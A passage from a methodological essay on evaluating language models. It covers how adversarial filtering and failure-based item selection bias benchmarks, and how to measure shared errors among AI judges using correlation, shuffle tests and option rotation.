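*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, an automatic filter that removes items that are too easy to predict. Crowdsourced items often contain giveaways, such as a word that appears mostly with one answer, and a model can score well by learning these. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues that AFLite catches even giveaways nobody had identified, whereas earlier methods handled only known ones.

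Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, investigated what such filtering does to comparisons between models. They adapted AFLite to test items as follows:

1. A chosen model converts every item into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers each learn to predict answers from these numbers, using a random part of a separate training set.
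3. The researchers remove every test item that more than a set share of the classifiers get right.
4. They repeat this until a round removes few items.

They did this with 18 different filter models on four datasets. On one natural language inference dataset, where guessing scores 33%, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

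The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter model. Some of this was noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few items can change the order. But the model used as the filter nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose. Noise alone would have moved some filter models up, so this looks like a real bias against them.

Stronger filter models also left more items on which human annotators disagreed, and some of these may have more than one defensible answer.

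People can also select the items, as in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), where annotators wrote items to fool a particular model. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large, the target in two of the three rounds, scored markedly below chance (about 33%) on these items. A score below chance reflects how people chose the items as well as what the model can do.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl accept the concerns that lead people to filter test items, but argue that test makers can address them directly with an unfiltered test that covers the full range of relevant language, has consistent labels, includes enough items to detect differences, and discourages harmful biases. Filtering works against coverage because it removes whatever the filter model has already mastered, and against consistent labels because it favours disputed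 items.

### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required contributors to try their questions on several models before submitting them. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short written answer could pass only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

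The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed the filter, they would have made up 27% of the 13,000. The organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so some wrong keys could easily have survived review. After two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues still estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%.

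It is harder to tell how much the filter lowered the scores of the models used in it. On text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8%, while o3-mini, a model from the same company that was not used in the filter, scored 13.4%. The filter may have lowered o1's score, but o3-mini's lead came mostly from mathematics and physics, and it may just be better at those subjects. Grok 2, which was also not used in the filter, scored only 3.2%. Scoring the same models on an unfiltered sample of the submissions would show how large the filter's effect was.

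*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, had the same problem with a filter that works in the opposite direction. It kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer, which could inflate those families' scores. The paper compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside them and found a large difference, which it attributes to the strong performance of Claude and GPT models. That is plausible, but the filter may also have helped those models.

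### A set of items that AI judges got wrong

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, which gave seven AI judges 2,092 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one containing a planted error. Most judges scored above 90% on most kinds of pair, so they made a harder set from the 245 pairs that at least one judge got wrong. They recognised that selecting pairs this way was circular, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro build another 139 hard pairs without regard to the judges' mistakes.

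Fabricated facts were the planted error in a quarter of the original pairs but 62% of the filtered ones. GPT-4o-mini got only 12.5% of these filtered pairs right, so its mistakes probably put many of them in the set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 92.4% right, a gap of 80 points, compared with 54 points on the independently built pairs with fabricated facts. The two sets differ in other ways, but a filter based on any judge's mistakes will tend to exaggerate the weakest judge's problems.

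A smaller result reversed when the items changed. On pairs where the planted error was an omission, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet by 11.3 points in the filtered set but trailed it by 3.4 points in the independent set. The two sets contained only 39 and 30 such pairs, so chance could explain the reversal.

### Failures that disappear on a second run

A model may get an item wrong once and right the next time. Suppose an evaluator always solves 60 of 100 items, always fails 20, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. On the first run it fails about 30 items, the 20 it always fails and about 10 of those it solves half the time. If the tester keeps those 30 and runs the evaluator again, it will get about 5 of them right. Its score on these items rises from 0% to about 17%, although the evaluator hasn't changed.

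This is regression to the mean. When an extreme result comes partly from luck, the next result will usually be less extreme, because the luck doesn't carry over.

It helps explain why the four models that screened every question for Humanity's Last Exam scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam rather than zero. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers. There may be other causes too, because the rules let some multiple-choice questions through after one model had answered correctly, and contributors revised questions during review.

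More recently, Jeong (2026) found larger recoveries in *OpenBioRQ*. Jeong collected unsolved biomedical research questions and graded answers against a checklist of points that a good answer should cover, counting a question as solved if the model earned at least half the credit. Jeong then selected 657 questions that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 had all failed. When the three models tried them again, they solved 26.6%, 11.7% and 6.2% respectively. Jeong had also lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.3 to 0, so the recovery may be partly an effect of the new setting.

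Jeong then filtered again and kept the 423 questions that all three models had failed both times, but this set wasn't stable either. Another run at temperature 0 changed the outcome for 46.5% of the borderline questions, and Jeong withdrew an earlier estimate that 85.8% of the set would stay the same.

The second round of filtering also created a large gap between two similar models:

| Model | Solved, of 657 questions | Solved, of 423 questions |
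|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (in the filter) | 26.6% | 0% |
| GLM-5 (its predecessor, not in the filter) | 26.1% | 16.6% |

The two models did equally well on the 657 questions. GLM-5.1 scores zero on the 423 only because Jeong removed every question it had solved. Jeong points this out and warns readers not to compare the two columns. Someone who saw only the second column could easily conclude that the older model was better.

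Regression to the mean can also make training look more effective than it was. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) follows a small model as it learns to predict what computer programs will do. The model was tested on items it had got wrong before training, so its score was almost certain to rise after the first round, and the researchers describe that gain as inflated by selection. They also had sets of 400 programs that they had not selected by failure. Across four separate runs, accuracy on these sets rose from 40–55% to 65–73% after three rounds, so the model had improved.

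### Remedies and what they cost

The most useful precaution is to set aside a random sample of candidate items before running any model on them. This sample can be used to estimate each evaluator's ordinary error rate and how strongly its errors correlate with the others'. But most of the items will be easy, and experts must still check their answer keys. With 200 items, an error rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus six percentage points.

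Another option is to filter with models that won't take part in the comparison. They should be about as capable as the evaluators, since weaker models would let through items that the evaluators find easy. They should also be no more closely related to one evaluator than to another, which is hard to arrange. When Jeong replaced all three filter models with others of the same lineage, the new models still selected 72% of the original set. Kim and colleagues found that even models from unrelated companies may share errors with the most accurate evaluators. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different filter models, which may spread the disadvantage more evenly, but they note that this costs much more and would still favour disputed items.

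Rerunning the filter model before accepting a failure removes some of the items it failed by chance. In the example with 100 items, requiring two failures leaves about 25 items, 5 of which the evaluator failed by chance, and requiring three leaves 22 or 23, with 2 or 3 failed by chance. Each extra run requires another pass through the surviving items. Reruns don't make the set fair to the filter model, because the 20 items it can never solve all remain. They also raise the share of items with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong every time.

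To separate wrong keys from real weaknesses, a tester can require that something outside the panel gets the item right. *EvoBench* (2026) does this for models that predict river flow. It flags a group of cases when at least two independently built models do badly, but gives the group more weight in the next round only if an established reference model predicts it acceptably and the data are physically plausible. If the reference model fails too, the data are probably at fault. For AI evaluators, a human expert could be the reference. However, the tester will discard some sound items that the reference also gets wrong, and these may include the items that reveal the most widely shared blind spots.

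The tester should also record every rejected item, including earlier drafts. If a model solves a question 80% of the time, an author who tries five trivially different versions has a 67% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.8⁵), and a tester who sees only the final submission won't know about the other four attempts. These records are easy to keep, although contributors may not want to share their drafts.

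With records and a random sample of the rejected items, a tester can undo much of the bias by weighting. In the example of evaluators A and B, the tester might keep all 300 items that A failed out of 1,000, plus a random tenth of the 700 that A solved. The tester then weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item that A solved counts ten times.

| Items | Candidates | Kept | B's errors among those kept | Weight | Weighted errors |
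|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed | 300 | 300 | 174 | 1 | 174 |
| A solved | 700 | 70 | 12.6 | 10 | 126 |
| Total | 1,000 | 370 | 186.6 | | 300 |

Without weights, B's error rate appears to be 186.6/370, or 50%. Weighting gives the correct rate of 300/1,000, or 30%, and the correct correlation of 0.4. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* lists this method, inverse probability weighting, as a valid correction for Berkson's paradox.

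The weighted estimate is less precise because 70 items have to represent 700. Its standard error is about 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for 370 items drawn entirely at random. Weighting can't correct the bias if the tester kept none of the items that A solved, because no weight can make up for items that had no chance of selection.

### When filtering is the right method

Filtering is a good way to *find* blind spots. Suppose three evaluators share a misconception that makes them all fail 100 of 10,000 candidate items. On the rest, each evaluator errs independently 30% of the time, so all three fail about 270 more by chance (0.3³ = 2.7%). An expert who reads only the roughly 370 items that all three failed will find all 100 affected items, compared with about four in 370 items chosen at random.

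For this purpose the tester should filter with the panel itself, since an outside model might not share its misconception. People can also write items to expose the models' weaknesses. *Adversarial NLI* reports that non-expert annotators were remarkably creative at this when they had good incentives, though other people had to verify that each item was correct.

But the filtered set can't show how common the misconception is. The misconception affects 27% of the items the expert reads but only 1% of the original candidates (100 of 10,000). The tester can calculate the second figure if someone counted the rejected candidates. That figure still describes only this pool, and writers trying to fool the models may have produced far more such items than the panel would meet in ordinary use.

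To learn how reliably the misconception causes errors, the tester should write new items of the same kind and keep all the sound ones, whether or not the panel gets them right. If all three evaluators fail the same 45 of 50, the blind spot is real and severe. If all three fail only one or two, about what independent errors would produce (2.7% of 50 is 1.35), the original pattern may have been a coincidence that the expert noticed after reading hundreds of failures.

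## Measuring whether agreement exceeds what accuracy, difficulty and format explain

Suppose five evaluators have judged several hundred items and agree on most of them. Before attributing this agreement to a shared blind spot, we need to rule out three other explanations. The evaluators may agree because they are accurate, because hard items mislead all of them, or because the layout or the order of the options pushes them towards the same answer. Each explanation needs its own null model, since a model that accounts for accuracy does not rule out difficulty or layout.

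Accuracy is the easiest of the three factors to allow for. The tester marks every verdict right or wrong and calculates φ (phi), the correlation between two evaluators' errors. This is the ρ in the formula for false agreement. If the errors are independent, φ is about zero whether the evaluators are right 60% or 95% of the time.

Difficulty can raise φ even when nothing else connects the evaluators. Suppose two evaluators each err on 5% of easy items and 45% of hard ones, half the items are hard, and the errors are independent within each half. Each evaluator errs on 25% of items overall, so they would err together on 6.25% if every item were equally difficult. Instead, they err together on 0.25% of the easy items and 20.25% of the hard ones, or 10.25% overall, and φ is (0.1025 − 0.0625)/(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.21.

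To find out how much of φ comes from difficulty, the tester can sort the items into difficulty bands and shuffle each evaluator's errors separately within each band. Shuffling keeps each evaluator's error rate in every band but removes any tendency for evaluators to err on the same items within a band. In the example, φ would stay at about 0.21 after shuffling, so the evaluators' errors overlap no more than difficulty explains.

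### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli applied this kind of test to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, with its 100 human labels per item. A third of each sample came from items with low human disagreement, a third from the middle and a third from items with high disagreement.
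2. Each judge labelled every item, and a label counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.
3. Kohli calculated φ for all 36 pairs of judges. On the main dataset, MNLI, it averaged 0.391.
4. Kohli converted the average into an effective number of votes.

The conversion compares the panel with a smaller panel of independent judges. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n. If k votes have an average correlation of φ, averaging them divides the variance by only k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), so this is the number of independent votes that would reduce noise equally well:

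9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18

The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. At a φ of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes (1/0.391). The figure describes how much noise averaging removes, so the panel isn't necessarily exactly as accurate as two judges.

To see how independent judges would have done on the same items, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label, separately for each correct label and each band of human disagreement. A simulation drew the nine votes independently at those rates, 10,000 times per item. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, but the real majority was right only 72.0%, hardly better than the best single judge (71.8%).

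The shuffle test supports the same conclusion. Across 10,000 shuffles within the three bands, φ averaged 0.060, equivalent to about six effective votes, and never reached 0.391.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Asking the judges to reason in writing before voting raised φ to 0.456 and cut the effective number of votes to 1.94. Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. That is possible, but written reasoning could also have led all the judges to the same strict reading of the labels, and Kohli didn't compare their reasoning traces.

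### Shared errors or a shared reading?

The "errors" in this study are departures from a human majority, on items most of which are in ChaosNLI because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the judges sharing a reading that many people would defend. All nine judges missed the same 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from the third of items with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

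The instructions may also have contributed. Kohli asked the judges for "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" without defining these labels. The judges may all have applied a looser or stricter standard than ChaosNLI's "definitely correct", and so departed from the human majority in the same direction.

Kohli checked the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed on the label. The effective number of votes rose only to 2.67, which implies a φ of about 0.30, so ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. However, up to a fifth of people still chose another label on these items, and those who agreed may share a mistake. Kohli reports no shuffle test for this subset, so the result doesn't show how much of the remaining correlation comes from difficulty.

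A second check used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the answer key doesn't depend on a vote. The effective number was 1.99, so the low figure isn't limited to items that people disagree on.

Wrong answer keys could still explain part of the excess agreement, because they have a large effect when the judges are accurate. Suppose nine judges each get 95% of two-option items right, with independent errors, and 3% of the keys are wrong. Each judge will appear to err on 7.7% of items, and any two judges will appear to err together on 2.95%. That gives a φ of 0.33 and only about 2.5 effective votes, even though the judges' actual errors are independent.

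Kohli's judges are fairly old, but newer ones also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On items where Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Faulty human labels may explain some of this agreement.

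### Allowing for accuracy when wrong answers differ

φ counts two evaluators as erring together even if they give different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that treats different wrong answers as a disagreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models choose the same option. If the models report a probability for each option, it is the chance that two answers drawn from those probabilities would match. For items with m options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, expected agreement is

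a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. (When the measure uses probabilities, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option.)

The same raw agreement is much more suspicious between two weak models than between two strong ones, because accuracy explains less of it. Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option items. If each is 90% accurate, expected agreement is 81.3% and κ is 0.46. If each is 50% accurate, expected agreement is 33.3% and κ is 0.85.

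Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They also found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, after controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

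The formula assumes that all items are equally hard and all wrong options equally likely to be chosen. Goel and colleagues checked the first assumption and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. But in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two kinds of multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues used, estimating a difficulty for every answer option. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

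This doesn't show that the models err independently. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model picks the same wrong option, their null attributes the match to a tempting option and doesn't count it as excess agreement. When they fitted the null to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed uncorrelated, but correlation among them emerged as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough null can account for any pattern of agreement.

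A tester should therefore measure difficulty independently of the panel, for example by how many people get an item wrong. This is imperfect, because an item can be easy for people but hard for any language model. Whether to treat that as ordinary difficulty or as a shared blind spot depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer who relies on the panel to catch errors should treat it as a blind spot.

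*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses another null, based on how often the wrong answers of models outside the pair match on the same question. This null accounts for tempting wrong options and is good for finding pairs that are unusually alike. It can't reveal a mistake that nearly all models make, because such a mistake also raises the expected agreement.

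### Option letters, shared seeds and shared prompts

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that much of the apparent pattern of models failing the same groups of questions came from the format. A tester might mistake this pattern for a shared gap in knowledge. Ali gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options along by one letter each time. The models were fairly small, with at most 22 billion parameters.

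Beyond differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was that some questions tended to be answered right or wrong together. When the answer options were moved, this pattern followed the letter of the right answer. It should have stayed with the same questions if missing knowledge were the cause. A question's place in the new pattern correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the place, in the earlier pattern, of questions that had the same answer letter, and at only −0.06 to 0.16 with its own earlier place.

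One model, Llama-3.2-1B, was largely responsible. It answered "A" in 81% of its replies to the original versions, so its correct answers to questions whose answer was A looked like knowledge. When Ali removed the model, the main pattern fell within the range that differences in skill and guessing could produce, though a smaller excess remained elsewhere.

Ali also tested single models repeatedly. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so whether it gets one question right on a run shouldn't correlate with whether it gets another right. Ali detected no correlation in 12 sets of runs that used a separate random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices) for each answer. A correlation appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed, because random numbers that made the model more likely to answer "B" to one question did the same for the others. It also appeared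 when the questions in a run shared worked examples in the prompt.

The remedy for letter preferences is to count a question as right only if the model answers it correctly in all four orders. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference does this at most one time in 256. Under this rule, only a marginal excess of agreement remained, and it disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each group of near-duplicates, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

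This doesn't contradict Kohli's result, because Ali's test controls for overall skill and difficulty and checks for extra groupings among questions. It would also miss many such groupings, since it detected a simulated second skill half as strong as the first in only about a fifth of trials. In Kohli's study, reversing the label order left φ almost unchanged at 0.399, so label order doesn't explain that correlation.

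Judges that compare two answers need a similar check. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one of its stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

### Confident agreement on wrong answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On the science test GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of the question runs. The shared answer was wrong in 48% of those runs (95% confidence interval 40–56%).

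Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. The null shuffles each model's wrong answers, which preserves any preference the model has for particular letters.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected under the null | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
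| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

Models from different companies therefore seem to share some confident errors, but the null doesn't account for tempting wrong options or incorrect answer keys. Ding warns that a few of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled. On one of them, all four models answered D, but the key was B.

Ding also attributes part of the models' confidence to option positions, because GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the right answer was equally common at each letter in the original 48 questions, so a letter preference alone shouldn't lower accuracy on average. The drop may be partly chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, or the model may have remembered the original order. A mistake in matching the answer key to the new order would also lower the measured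 accuracy.

### A short analysis plan

1. **Separate the item types.** The tester should calculate everything separately for clear, ambiguous and new items, and leave out items chosen because panel members had failed them, since that selection distorts φ.
2. **Shuffle within difficulty bands.** The bands should come from people or from models outside the panel. Using more than one number of bands will show whether the result depends on that choice. In Kohli's study, going from three bands to ten raised the share of the MNLI accuracy gap that difficulty explained from 6.8% to 13.5%.
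3. **Rotate the options.** Each evaluator should see every order of a two-option item and at least four rotations of a four-option one, with the layout otherwise unchanged.
4. **Repeat the runs with separate seeds.** Errors that recur are better evidence of a shared blind spot than errors that come and go.
5. **Report intervals.** The tester should resample whole items, keeping all the evaluators' answers to an item together. To generalise to other evaluators, the tester should also resample evaluators rather than pairs.

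The fourth step can separate stable errors from noise. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on each item correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Once the average for each item and run was removed, the variation left within a single model was essentially uncorrelated. Running one model more often would therefore reduce the noise but not the error it shares with the others.

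Comparing φ between item types takes some care because the evaluators' error rates limit how high it can go. By a formula that Gorbett and colleagues give, φ can't exceed 0.35 if one evaluator errs on 5% of items and the other on 30%, even if the second makes every mistake the first makes. The tester can divide φ by its maximum before comparing item types with very different error rates.

### How many items are enough

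Finding no shared errors in a sample doesn't show that there are none. If the true rate of shared errors is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the rate. Finding none in 60 items is compatible with a rate of about 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 items with no shared errors.

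Measuring φ also requires enough errors. If two evaluators each err on 10% of items, a tester needs about 200 items for a roughly 80% chance of telling a φ of 0.3 from independent errors, assuming the individual error rates are known. If each errs on only 2%, 200 items will contain about one joint error even when φ is 0.3, so the tester will learn very little.

### Reading the three item types together

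Suppose a panel of five evaluators judges 400 items of each type, with rotated options and checked keys. On ambiguous items, an answer counts as an error only if it is outside the accepted set. The tester also gives the items to groups of five people. The figures are invented:

| | Clear, public items | Ambiguous items | New, clear items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five evaluators give the same answer | 76% | 62% | 62% |
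| All five people in a group give the same answer | 71% | 18% | 60% |
| Average error rate of an evaluator | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| Average φ | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| φ after shuffling within difficulty bands | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Excess φ (95% interval) | 0.25 (0.15 to 0.35) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) | 0.23 (0.14 to 0.32) |
| Effective number of votes | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Items on which all five give the same wrong answer | 4 | 0 | 6 |

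The evaluators are unanimous equally often on ambiguous and new items. People are unanimous nearly as often as the evaluators on new items, as one would expect when there is one right answer, but rarely on ambiguous ones, so the evaluators probably share a default reading of the ambiguous items. There is little sign that this reading leads them into error, since the excess φ on those items is close to zero. If the tester had accepted only the most popular human answer, some of the evaluators' matching answers would have counted as shared errors.

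On clear items, φ is well above what difficulty explains, so the evaluators share errors. The excess is almost as large on new items, so memorised answers can't be the main cause, and a shared heuristic or false belief is more likely.

The ambiguous items produced no shared wrong answers, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75% (3/400). The new items produced six, a rate of 1.5% with an interval of roughly 0.6% to 3.2%, so the tester can't say whether shared errors are more common there than on clear items, where the rate was 1%. Reading the ten items with shared errors closely would be more useful than refining φ, because they may all depend on the same kind of fact. The tester can then write new items to check this.
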